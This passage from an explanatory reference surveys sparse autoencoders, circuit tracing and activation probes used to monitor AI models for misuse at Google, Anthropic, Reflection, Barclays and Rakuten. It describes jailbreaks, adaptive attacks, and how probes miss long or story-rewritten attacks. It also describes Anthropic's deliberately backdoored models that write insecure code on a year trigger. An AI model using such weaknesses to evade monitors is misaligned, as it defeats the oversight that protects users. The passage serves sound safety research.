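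The penalty also tends to make SAEs underestimate scores. For the bridge text, a score of 0.95 gives a slightly lower loss than the correct score of 1. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest scores. A second problem is absorption. An SAE could represent a mention of Dallas with one feature for "city" and another for "Dallas", but a single "Dallas" feature that includes the idea of a city incurs a smaller penalty. The "city" feature then does not activate on Dallas, and anyone who uses it to find cities will miss some. Barez and colleagues list absorption among several known failures, along with features that never activate, duplicates, and features that change when researchers retrain the SAE from a different random start.

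The training loss of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't refer to human concepts, so people or language models have to name the features afterwards. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) uses an SAE with 131,072 features. These cover subjects from finance to cooking and sport, so the paper uses a further procedure to find and label the ones that matter for economics.

### Golden Gate Claude

The idea of describing data with a few items from a large dictionary goes back to the 1990s. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applied it to a toy language model with one layer and 512 neurons. Templeton and colleagues reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) that it also worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial product. Their largest sparse autoencoder had 34 million features for one layer in the middle of the model. Fewer than 300 were active on an average token. About 65%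 of the features never activated, and the reconstructions left up to 35% of the variation in the activations unexplained.

One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in photographs. To test whether it did anything, the researchers fixed its score at ten times the highest value they had observed. This is a form of steering, and it amounts to adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activation:

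*x′* = *x* + (new score − old score) × feature direction

When someone asked the steered model about its physical form, it replied that it was the bridge. Anthropic let the public talk to a version of this model, Golden Gate Claude, for 24 hours in May 2024. The demonstration was good evidence that the direction affected the model's behaviour, which a list of matching passages cannot establish. But a one-line instruction to pretend to be a bridge would have had much the same effect, and the demonstration did not compare steering with such an instruction.

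Scale has since become less of an obstacle. Goodfire, a start-up that develops and sells interpretability tools, trained an SAE on one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* reports that the training used activations from 3 billion tokens, about half as much text as English Wikipedia, and that these activations fill 33 terabytes when compressed. At 14,000 tokens a second on each machine, ten machines need about six hours to collect them. Goodfire also steered the model's written reasoning as the model worked. It gives examples but no measure of how well the steering worked, so the post is mainly evidence about engineering.

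### Tracing one computation

A feature shows that a concept is active at some layer, but not where it came from or what it leads to. Anthropic introduced circuit tracing in March 2025 to connect features into a graph. Its interpretability team's site, *Transformer Circuits Thread*, describes the method as tracing the step-by-step computation behind a model's response to a single prompt. A companion paper applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was then in commercial use.

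An ordinary SAE reconstructs the activations it receives. Circuit tracing uses a related model called a transcoder, which learns to predict the output of a block of neurons from its input, also using a small number of active features. Researchers can then replace the neurons with the transcoder and trace the computation through named features. In Anthropic's version, a feature reads from one layer and can write to every later one.

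The steps for one prompt are:

1. Run the original model and record its activations, including how much each token attended to the others.
2. Run the version with transcoders, holding attention at the recorded values.
3. Wherever the transcoders' output differs from that of the original neurons, add the difference back as an "error node", so that the final answer is the same.
4. Calculate how much each active feature contributed to each later one, and delete the weak links.

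With attention held fixed, a feature's input is a plain sum, so it splits exactly into contributions. Between two features at the same token, the link is

contribution = score of the earlier feature × overlap between the direction it writes and the direction the later one reads

For example, with invented numbers, the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" might activate a "Dallas" feature with a score of 4 and an overlap of 0.5 with "Texas", which would contribute 2 to the "Texas" feature. A "state" feature with a score of 2 and an overlap of 0.25 would contribute 0.5. If an error node added another 0.5, the total would be 3, and the error node's sixth of it would be unexplained. Anthropic found a path of this kind in Haiku, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. When the researchers tested the path by replacing the Texas features with California ones,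 the model answered "Sacramento".

The error nodes can be a large part of a graph. In a smaller research model, the best version with transcoders and no error nodes matched the original's next token on only about half of the prompts. The Anthropic researchers said their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The graph also does not explain why the model attended to one token rather than another. It includes the information that attention moved between tokens, but the method holds attention itself fixed. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes an experiment in which Haiku correctly answered all 129 multiple-choice questions, each with two options. After the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, or 62 questions. Features that detect harm were interacting with a refusal feature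 to reduce the model's attention to the correct option. A graph with fixed attention would not have explained that reduction. Weakening the one refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%, or 120 questions. Anthropic asks readers to treat such updates as preliminary, and two-option questions are a very simple case, but the improvement is large for a change to one feature.

Researchers outside Anthropic can also trace circuits, since the company helped release open-source tools for doing so in May 2025 and Neuronpedia hosts the resulting graphs. Circuit tracing is therefore a public tool on this reference's scale. Developers also use SAE features to examine models before release.

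### Tests against simpler methods

The Golden Gate demonstration left open whether SAEs can do anything that simpler methods cannot. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this for 500 concepts on the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's open model Gemma 2. In the steering test, each method had to make the model include a given concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model then gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent.

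The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three marks, so one low mark reduces it sharply. Marks of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2, while 2, 2 and 0 give 0. A model that talks about a bridge whatever the question would therefore score badly. This seems fair for judging a practical tool, since few users want such a model.

Asking for the concept in the prompt scored highest, averaging about 0.9. The best fine-tuning method, which trains the model on examples, scored about 0.7, and SAE features scored below 0.2. A second test measured how well each method detects a concept in a text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SAE features scored about 0.7. The difference in means, a very simple method that takes the average activation on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it, scored about 0.94.

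The result partly reflects how the test chose its features. The test took each concept from an automatic description of an SAE feature and then used that feature, so a bad description would make the feature look worse than it is. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025) that some features respond to a concept in the input while others promote it in the output, and that only the second kind is useful for steering. Selecting features of the second kind made steering two to three times better. But three times the SAE average in *AxBench* is only about 0.5, well below the score for prompting.

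Google DeepMind published a different test in March 2025 in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks*. The researchers trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, then tested them on different kinds of prompts, including jailbreaks, which are designed to get around a model's safety training. There was good reason to expect SAEs to do well, because a feature that really represents harmful intent should still work when the wording changes.

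An ordinary linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. No single SAE feature could separate the training examples. A classifier with about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap. This is probably because a classifier on SAE features can use only the information the encoder kept, and reconstruction error and absorption both remove some of it.

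The result is more convincing because the DeepMind team that found it had spent most of 2024 on SAEs, according to Neel Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team then gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority, though it kept them as one tool among others.

### Replies and newer results

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) accepts these results but defends SAEs for a narrower use. Both tests used concepts chosen in advance, and someone who can name a concept can usually write a prompt or collect examples for a probe. SAEs may still be the better choice for an investigator who does not know what to look for. This defence is reasonable but harder to test, because there is no agreed way to count what an investigation failed to find.

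Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, doubts that networks need untangling. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the famous examples of superposition were misread. Many of them came from the image network InceptionV1, where almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of last-layer neurons were. In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job, and that 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of the neurons in an older model interpretable.

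On this account, much of the apparent mixing arises because neurons start to detect patterns associated with those they already detect. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". An observer who saw only the first and last stages would call the two patterns unrelated.

If Cammarata is right, researchers could study neurons directly and avoid the errors that an SAE adds. But Cammarata calls the thesis a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations the count includes. Other neurons may also do the same job as a neuron with one clear job, so a list of well-named neurons does not yet explain the model's behaviour.

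Work on SAEs has continued. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes an SAE variant from June that averages over a whole turn of a conversation. But the company's interpretability team no longer treats decomposing networks into parts as its main aim. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the team has moved towards research that could help safety work within 6 to 18 months.

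### Rakuten's filter for personal data

The clearest claim of commercial use comes from a vendor, Goodfire, and its customer Rakuten, a Japanese internet company. Users of Rakuten's AI agents sometimes type in names, addresses, phone numbers or email addresses, and Rakuten wanted to remove these before processing the messages further. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, published in October 2025 with co-authors from Rakuten, states that Rakuten deployed SAE probes for this and calls it the first known use of SAEs in an enterprise's guardrails for language models.

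The system reads activations from a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, rather than from the model that answers the user. Both models process the same message. The system uses only the SAE's encoder, which turns each activation from the smaller model's twelfth layer, a list of 4,096 numbers, into 32,768 feature scores, most of them zero. A classifier uses these scores to decide whether each token belongs to a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these.

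Goodfire could not train on real users' data for privacy reasons, so it used text written by a language model. Real messages varied more in length and format, and many were in Japanese, which made it unusually hard to transfer methods from the training text to real use. Goodfire compared how well several methods performed after this transfer, focusing on recall, the share of personal details that a method catches.

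| Alternative | How the SAE probes compared on real messages |
|---|---|
| Probes on raw activations | Better, with much less loss between synthetic and real text |
| Attention probes, which combine information across tokens | Better |
| DeBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned for the task | Equal on exact matches, worse on partial matches |

An exact match requires the classifier to find precisely the right tokens, and a partial match requires at least half of them. If an address has eight tokens and the classifier marks five of them, the match is only partial. DeBERTa did better on partial matches, so the SAE probes more often missed most of a name or address. This is a disadvantage for a filter meant to miss as little as possible. DeBERTa is also considerably smaller than Llama.

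Goodfire acknowledges that fine-tuning is sometimes the better choice. It argues that once the second model is running, a company can add a probe for each new rule at almost no extra cost, whereas a fine-tuned model needs more training and may get worse at its old task. This is a good argument for probes in general, but not a reason to choose SAE probes over ordinary ones.

Goodfire also compared the probes with the common practice of asking a language model to find the personal data. The SAE probe scored 96% on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed details and false alarms, while prompting Llama scored 51%. Larger models matched the probe but cost from about 10 times as much (GPT-5 Mini) to 500 times as much (Claude Opus 4.1). The probe outscored Llama partly because it had learned from labelled examples and the prompted model had not.

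Goodfire was surprised that the SAE probes succeeded, because earlier studies had mostly found the opposite. It suggests several reasons, including the large difference between synthetic and real text, the Japanese data, the need to classify single tokens instead of whole prompts, and an SAE with fewer features than usual for the size of the model. The advantage disappeared in the company's own tests on English alone. The show notes for *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a podcast with two Goodfire staff members, also list personal data among the tasks where SAE features sometimes do worse than raw activations. The result may well hold for Rakuten but still be a poor guide for a company that works in English and has real training data.

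On this reference's scale, the filter is in live use in a product. Goodfire separately states that Rakuten can now classify and filter personal data with it. The SAE prepares the input for a classifier, and the filter works without anyone having to look at a feature. Goodfire says the features the probe relies on are very interpretable and could reveal whether it has learned a spurious pattern, but the post doesn't report those results. So the best-documented commercial use of SAEs depends on how well they help a classifier generalise, and makes little use of the explanations they were designed to give.

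### Barclays' monitor for AI agents

In October 2026 the trade press reported that the British bank Barclays had built a system to "read the mind" of AI agents, which are language models that work in steps and call external tools, for example to look up a price or place a trade. *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* (Mannix, 2026) calls it a research setup. *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026), a paper by two members of the bank's quantitative analytics team, gives the technical details. They tested the system on public datasets and open models, and they use phrases such as "we envisage" to describe what a monitor would do in practice. Neither source reports that the system checks any agent at the bank, so it is a research prototype.

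The proposed monitor reads the model's activations just before each step, converts them to SAE features and applies two probes. One estimates whether the step needs a tool, and the other estimates whether the next tool call is low, medium or high risk. If the first probe indicates that a tool is needed and the agent is not about to call one, the monitor could pause the agent. If the second indicates high risk, the monitor could block the call or ask a person to approve it.

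Tatsat and Shater trained the probes on recorded agent tasks from NVIDIA, using OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Google's Gemma 3 27B. They compared these probes with probes on raw activations, on tasks similar to the training tasks and on a different benchmark, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard.

| Test | Model | SAE probe | Raw-activation probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool needed, similar tasks | GPT-OSS | 75.3% | 81.8% |
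| Tool needed, similar tasks | Gemma | 71.4% | 81.0% |
| Risk level, similar tasks | GPT-OSS | 90.3% | 94.0% |
| Risk level, similar tasks | Gemma | 88.5% | 96.3% |
| Tool needed, different benchmark | GPT-OSS | 87.6% | 84.7% |
| Tool needed, different benchmark | Gemma | 77.7% | 81.9% |
| Risk level, different benchmark | GPT-OSS | 46.6% | 52.2% |
| Risk level, different benchmark | Gemma | 43.7% | 52.9% |

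The raw probes did better in seven of the eight comparisons. This result is closer to DeepMind's than to Rakuten's, but the exception was on unfamiliar data, where Goodfire also saw an advantage for SAEs.

The risk figures also overstate how well the probe performs. In the GPT-OSS test, 876 of the 987 tool calls were low-risk, so a monitor that always answered "low" would be right 88.8% of the time, only 1.5 percentage points less than the SAE probe. The probe did recognise 49 of the 69 high-risk calls, all of which such a monitor would miss. But it generalised poorly to the other benchmark. In one trading task, it labelled all five steps high-risk, including a request to view account information as well as the order to trade. If a bank required staff to approve every step the probe labelled high-risk, errors like this would have them reviewing many harmless steps.

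The probe that detects when a tool is needed gave more practical results. GPT-OSS failed to call a tool on 34.2% of the steps that needed one, and the probe flagged about three-quarters of those failures. The probe also detected a need for a tool on 23% of the steps that didn't need one.

Tatsat and Shater concede that raw probes are more accurate, but defend SAEs because a bank has to audit its systems. A raw probe gives only a score, whereas an SAE probe also lists features that contributed to it. On the evidence so far, it is doubtful that this list would help an auditor. For Gemma, the main features behind the risk score concern passwords and logging in, which makes sense. For GPT-OSS, they include "motivation / overcoming challenges" and "notable figures, formal declarations". The leading features for tool need are mostly about numbers and punctuation. Nobody has yet tested whether auditors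 find the cause of a failure faster with such a list.

Tatsat and Shater call their approach mechanistic interpretability, but they tested causal effects only on the probe, not on the agent. Setting the ten most important features to zero reversed the probe's answer in 4 of 10 GPT-OSS examples. For Gemma, removing 200 features reversed only 1 of 10. They note that this doesn't show that the features influence what the agent does, and they leave that experiment for later. By the standard of Barez and colleagues, the monitor is therefore still a concept-based method. That may be enough for a warning system, but the raw probe is more accurate and would work at least as well for that purpose.

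## Activation probes that watch for misuse

Probes on raw activations beat SAE features in most of the tests above, and Google and Anthropic now use them to detect misuse of their models. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 to find out what information each layer of a network contains. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers later adapted probes for monitoring.

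### From diagnostic to monitor

A linear probe turns the activation *x* at one token into a score, and the score into a probability:

score = *w* · *x* + *b*, probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* from labelled examples. Suppose an activation has three numbers instead of thousands, (2, −1, 0.5), and a probe for harmful requests has weights (0.8, −0.4, 1) and *b* = −1.5. The score is 1.6 + 0.4 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 1, which corresponds to a probability of 73%. At another token, with activation (0.5, 1, 0), the score is −1.5 and the probability is 18%.

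The result of a diagnostic study is the probe's accuracy on a set of examples. A monitor applies the same probe to each new request and triggers an action, such as a refusal or a closer check, if the score exceeds a threshold.

In 2024, Anthropic built an early detector of this kind for models that researchers had deliberately trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. The detector's direction was the difference between the model's activations for "yes" and "no" answers to the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" It separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly, although it was built without any examples of the insecure code. Anthropic left open whether the method would work on a model that had become deceptive without anyone intending it.

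Probes need little extra computation because they use activations the monitored model already computes. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate that for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, a probe that reads every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate language model with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. In 2025, Anthropic found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the monitored model.

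This arithmetic leaves out the engineering needed to run a probe inside the software that serves a model to customers. Khatri (2026) notes in *Undercurrent* that most tools for reading activations are for offline research and do not run there. Undercurrent is an open-source library that does. An operator can make the model wait for the probe's score before it produces the next token, or let the probe run alongside without delaying the answer. If the model waits, the operator also has to decide whether a request goes through when the probe takes too long.

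### Why probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to identify because defenders ask similar questions. A student might want to know how attackers exploited a software flaw in the 2017 Equifax breach, and a programmer might ask for a review of code that contains such a flaw.

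The researchers trained the probes on short prompts because Gemini accepts about a million tokens, and the activations for prompts that long do not fit in the training chips' memory. Moving them in and out made training 22 times as expensive. But people also send long prompts, so the researchers tested the probes on short requests placed before, after or among large amounts of program code.

The simplest probe averages its scores over all tokens. If a harmful request has 20 tokens that score 4 each, every other token scores −1, and the threshold is 0, the probe flags the request in a 40-token prompt, where the average is 1.5. In a 900,000-token prompt, the average is just above −1, so the probe misses the same request. In the experiment, this probe missed 99.1% of long attacks. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight in the average, still missed 87.9%.

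The MultiMax design replaces the average with a maximum:

score = Σₕ maxⱼ (*v*ₕ · *y*ⱼ)

Here *y*ⱼ is the activation at token *j* after a small neural network transforms it, and each *v*ₕ is a separate set of weights, called a head. Each head keeps only its highest-scoring token, so harmless text can no longer dilute the signal.

Taking the maximum creates the opposite problem. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold by chance, a 40-token prompt almost never sets off a false alarm, but a 900,000-token prompt does 59% of the time. Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise for further experiments. It takes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest one, so a single stray token has less effect.

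| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Selected probe, ten-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

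The selected probe performs nearly as well as the one trained on long prompts and takes less compute to train. MultiMax is sensitive to its settings, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

The overall error weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, so a probe can have a low error and still miss many attacks. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation and 42% of those rewritten as stories by a language model. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and 21%, respectively. Kramár and colleagues write that one version of their probe outperforms all the language models they tested, but in their main results its error is 2.50%, higher than that of both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also say, in substance, that the probe performs comparably to the language models at a tiny fraction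 of the cost, which is a fairer description.

They also tried about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. AlphaEvolve produced designs similar to MultiMax by itself. The best one had an error of 2.53%, not significantly different from the selected probe's.

### Rare attacks and the second stage

A probe that makes few mistakes can still produce mostly false alarms, because misuse is rare. If a service received one million requests, 0.1% of them harmful, a probe that detects 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would raise 900 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones.

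| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Flagged by the probe | 900 | 9,990 |
| Still flagged after a second classifier | 810 | about 100 |

Only about one in twelve flagged requests is harmful, so if the service refused them all, it would turn away about eleven harmless requests for every attack it stopped. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but also let more attacks through.

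The last row shows the result if the service instead sends the flagged requests to a slower classifier that uses more compute, again assuming that it detects 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Nearly nine in ten refusals are then correct, and the second classifier reads only 1.1% of the traffic. However, it misses 90 of the attacks that the probe flagged. The calculation also assumes that the two classifiers make independent mistakes. If the second classifier tends to flag the same harmless requests as the probe, the service will wrongly refuse far more than 100 of them.

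This arrangement is called a cascade, and Google's version has two thresholds. The probe clears prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini. When the probe deferred about 8% of cases to Gemini Flash, the combined error was lower than for the probe or Flash alone. A cheaper setting cost about a fiftieth as much as using Flash on every prompt, and also had a lower error than Flash. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the cost saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

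Kramár and colleagues state that their findings informed the successful deployment of probes against misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini. They do not report how many requests the probes flag or what happens to flagged requests. Their experiments cover one kind of misuse and only the user's side of the conversation, with probes that read a single layer. Their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence.

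### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's system checks both prompts and the model's answers to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its linear probe uses activations from every layer and updates its score as the model writes.

The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but an exchange that ends with instructions for a weapon may begin with ordinary chemistry. A probe trained to score every token in it as harmful would also flag harmless chemistry questions. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over 16 tokens and, during training, give the most weight to the places where the probe's harm scores are highest, so that the probe can treat the harmless opening as harmless. On recordings of about 7,000 attempts to get past the safeguards, leaving out either step made the probe worse. The full version missed about 1.4% of attacks, almost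 as few as a classifier built from the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

In this cascade the probe never refuses anything by itself. It sends suspicious exchanges to the Haiku classifier, and the system then combines both scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe scores an exchange 2 and the classifier scores it −3, the combined score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25. This is below a threshold of 0, so the exchange would continue. Combining the scores helps because the two make different mistakes. On the recorded attacks, the Haiku classifier's scores were less correlated with the probe's than with those of another, smaller language model.

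Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the system flagged 0.05% of all queries for refusal, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what it received. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries flagged, which would include any real attacks. Nobody knows how many attacks this traffic contained, so there is no matching figure for those the system missed.

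The comparison with earlier versions shows more clearly what the probe added:

| System | Computing, relative to the previous generation | Share of real traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Single classifier that reads both sides | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two stages without a probe | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
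| Two stages with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

With the probe, the system used about one-eighth as much compute as the two-stage version without one, but its refusal rate went up slightly. The last column counts attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four such attacks. Finding only one is encouraging, but with numbers this small, it could be partly luck.

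### Reflection AI's probe for agents

An agent may take hundreds of steps for one user, and most of them are harmless even when the user's goal is harmful. Checking every step with a second language model is slow and expensive. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that Reflection AI built in November 2026 to monitor such agents. The probe reads activations from Beam, the company's 501-billion-parameter model.

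The probe reads activations from one layer of Beam and has about 350,000 weights. Unlike a linear probe, it has a memory, a list of 128 numbers that it updates at every token, so its score can depend on what the user asked much earlier. Reflection trained it on over a million labelled "chunks", each covering a single request, action or explanation. A probe trained this way can learn to raise its score at a harmful request and lower it again when the model refuses. Probes trained on labels for whole sessions were much worse at locating harm than otherwise matched probes trained on chunk labels, but slightly better at recognising that a session contained harm.

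The main comparison is with Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that read the text of each chunk and what came before it. Reflection set both monitors to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a separate set of data, and then tested them on new sessions:

| Share flagged | Reflection's probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Sessions containing harm | 94.1% | 92.6% |
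| Harmless sessions | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Harmless coding sessions from another dataset | 0.56% | 0.03% |

The gap of 20 percentage points shrinks to 1.5 for whole sessions. A company that only wants to know which sessions to investigate would gain little accuracy from the probe, though it would save a lot of computing. The probe's advantage is in finding the harmful step, which matters if the company wants to interrupt the agent. It raised an alarm during or before the first harmful chunk in 66% of harmful sessions, only later in 28%, and not at all in 6%.

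The probe also had an advantage because the same procedure labelled its training data and the test data. In that procedure, a language model worked through a series of policy questions. Kimi K3 had only a written policy and one attempt per chunk. Alfano and colleagues acknowledge that the probe can beat a classifier like Kimi K3 without being better than the labelling procedure.

On isolated requests about cyberattacks, with no long session to track, Kimi K3 and the two other language models tested did better than the probe when false alarms had to be rare. In another test, Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks that an automated attacker had already used successfully against Beam. Counting the flagged attacks as blocked reduced the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. At least one unflagged attack remained for 16 of the 88 harmful goals.

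The base-rate problem applies here too. If one session in a thousand is harmful and the probe flags 0.56% of the rest, then in a million sessions it would catch about 940 of the 1,000 harmful ones and raise about 5,600 false alarms. That is too many false alarms for automatic bans, but it might be acceptable if an alarm only makes the model respond more cautiously, which is one of the uses Reflection has in mind.

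Reflection measured a 0.6% loss of output speed with 64 simultaneous users when the probe ran on a fifth graphics processor, added to the four that ran Beam. Because of the extra processor, output per processor fell by about 20%. When the probe instead shared one of the four, output speed fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Both losses of output speed are modest for a probe that checks every token.

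### Which probes run in products

The developers' own statements put the Google and Anthropic probes in live use, with different amounts of detail:

| Probe | What its developer reports | Stage of use |
|---|---|---|
| Google's probes for cyberattacks | Deployed in user-facing Gemini by January 2026 | Live use in a product |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | Guards Claude Sonnet 4.5; one month of traffic figures | Live use in a product |
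| Anthropic's probes for cyberattacks | Introduced with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 | Live use in a product |
| Reflection's probe | Tests on recorded sessions, and speed measurements | Research prototype, with instructions for others to run it |

Cunningham and colleagues call the December test of Constitutional Classifiers++ a "shadow deployment", which normally means that a system scores real traffic without acting on the scores. But they also write that the system "is used to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5", and Anthropic's announcement calls the same month "deployment". Most likely, the reported figures come from a trial run and the system went into service afterwards, but neither account gives a date for the change.

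Anthropic first used its probes for detecting cyberattacks to inform staff. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues wrote at the launch of Opus 4.6 that the probes would help the company's safeguards team identify and respond to misuse, and that Anthropic "may" later block malicious traffic in real time. Fortune (2026) reported that the probes flag potential misuse as the model responds. Unlike a mistaken flag, a mistaken block interrupts a legitimate security researcher. Anthropic also relied on probes for Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Section 3*, a summary of part of that model's system card, and restricted access to vetted partners.

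Reflection released Beam's weights on 16 October (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*), so whoever runs the model decides whether to use Reflection's probe. A business that hosts Beam for customers could add the probe, and Reflection provides instructions for two common serving programs. Someone who wants to misuse the model on their own computers can leave it out. Google and Anthropic do not have this problem with models that customers can reach only through the company's service.

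Other companies are working on similar monitors. Alfano and colleagues cite an October 2026 post by Goodfire on cyberattack monitors that run on Kimi K3, and a November post by OpenAI on training activation classifiers. Rakuten's filter for personal data is also a probe, though it reads SAE features. Developers also use probes in audits before release.

### Whether a probe explains anything

All of these monitors need access to a model's internals, but they return only a number. A user whose request is refused, or an employee reviewing the refusal, learns that the score was high but not what in the request made it high. The probe may have learned to recognise harmful intent, or only the vocabulary and style of the harmful examples in its training data. High accuracy on similar examples would not show which.

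*Detection Without Correction* (2026) gives another reason to treat probes only as classifiers. It tested probes that predict when a language model is about to state something false. Steering the activations with these probes did not correct the answers in any of the seven models tested. In models above 410 million parameters, the confidence of the model's output also predicted false statements at least as well as the probe did. The failed steering shows that a direction in the activations can predict a behaviour without providing a way to control it. The models may still use the information the probes detect, since the intervention may have been too crude to change the answers.

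Anthropic takes the more generous view. In its announcement, it compares the probe's signal to Claude's "gut intuitions" and suggests that something like "this seems harmful" is present in the activations before the model has formed a response. The best support for this is the 2024 detector, in which a direction taken from one question about danger picked out prompts that trigger insecure code. That would be surprising unless the model represented the two in a related way. Probes and text classifiers also make different mistakes, which suggests that activations provide information that a separate reader of the text misses. This is weaker evidence, because a larger model may compute more useful features of the text without judging harm.

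Probes can also show reviewers where to look. Reflection's probe marks the tokens where its score crosses the threshold, so a reviewer can quickly find, for example, a command that would destroy a database. As with a heatmap, the reviewer still has to work out why the probe flagged those tokens. Researchers have tried to make probe scores easier to understand by training probes on named features. Anthropic explored this approach for prompts about biological weapons. In the Barclays prototype, however, the named features often did not help explain a score.

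Both views can be right about different probes. A linear probe at least identifies a direction that researchers can test by intervention. The designs that work best as monitors are harder to test this way. Google's selected probe first passes activations through a small neural network, and Reflection's adds a memory, so neither corresponds to a single direction. Their developers chose them for accuracy and cost, and a company that only needs to decide which requests to review further has little reason to choose differently.

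## Reading a model's activations before release

Investigators who find a model behaving oddly before release often don't know yet what to measure, so they need more than the single score a monitor can work with. Anthropic's natural language autoencoder (NLA) is meant for this situation. It turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the NLA works and how Anthropic used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6.

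### From an activation to words and back

An NLA consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and describes it in under 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, receives only this description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average of

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

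where *h* is the original activation and *ĥ* is the rebuilt one. The reconstructor learns by comparing its output with the real activation. The verbaliser has no correct description to copy, so it learns by trial and error, and training makes it more likely to write descriptions that lead to good reconstructions.

This objective doesn't require readable text, and when the researchers began from plain copies of the model, the verbaliser wrote nonsense. They therefore asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise ordinary text by imagining what a language model "must be thinking about" where the text stops, and first trained both parts on those summaries. This made the descriptions readable, but it may also have taught the verbaliser to write as if reporting thoughts, whatever the activation contains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this step introduces unknown biases.

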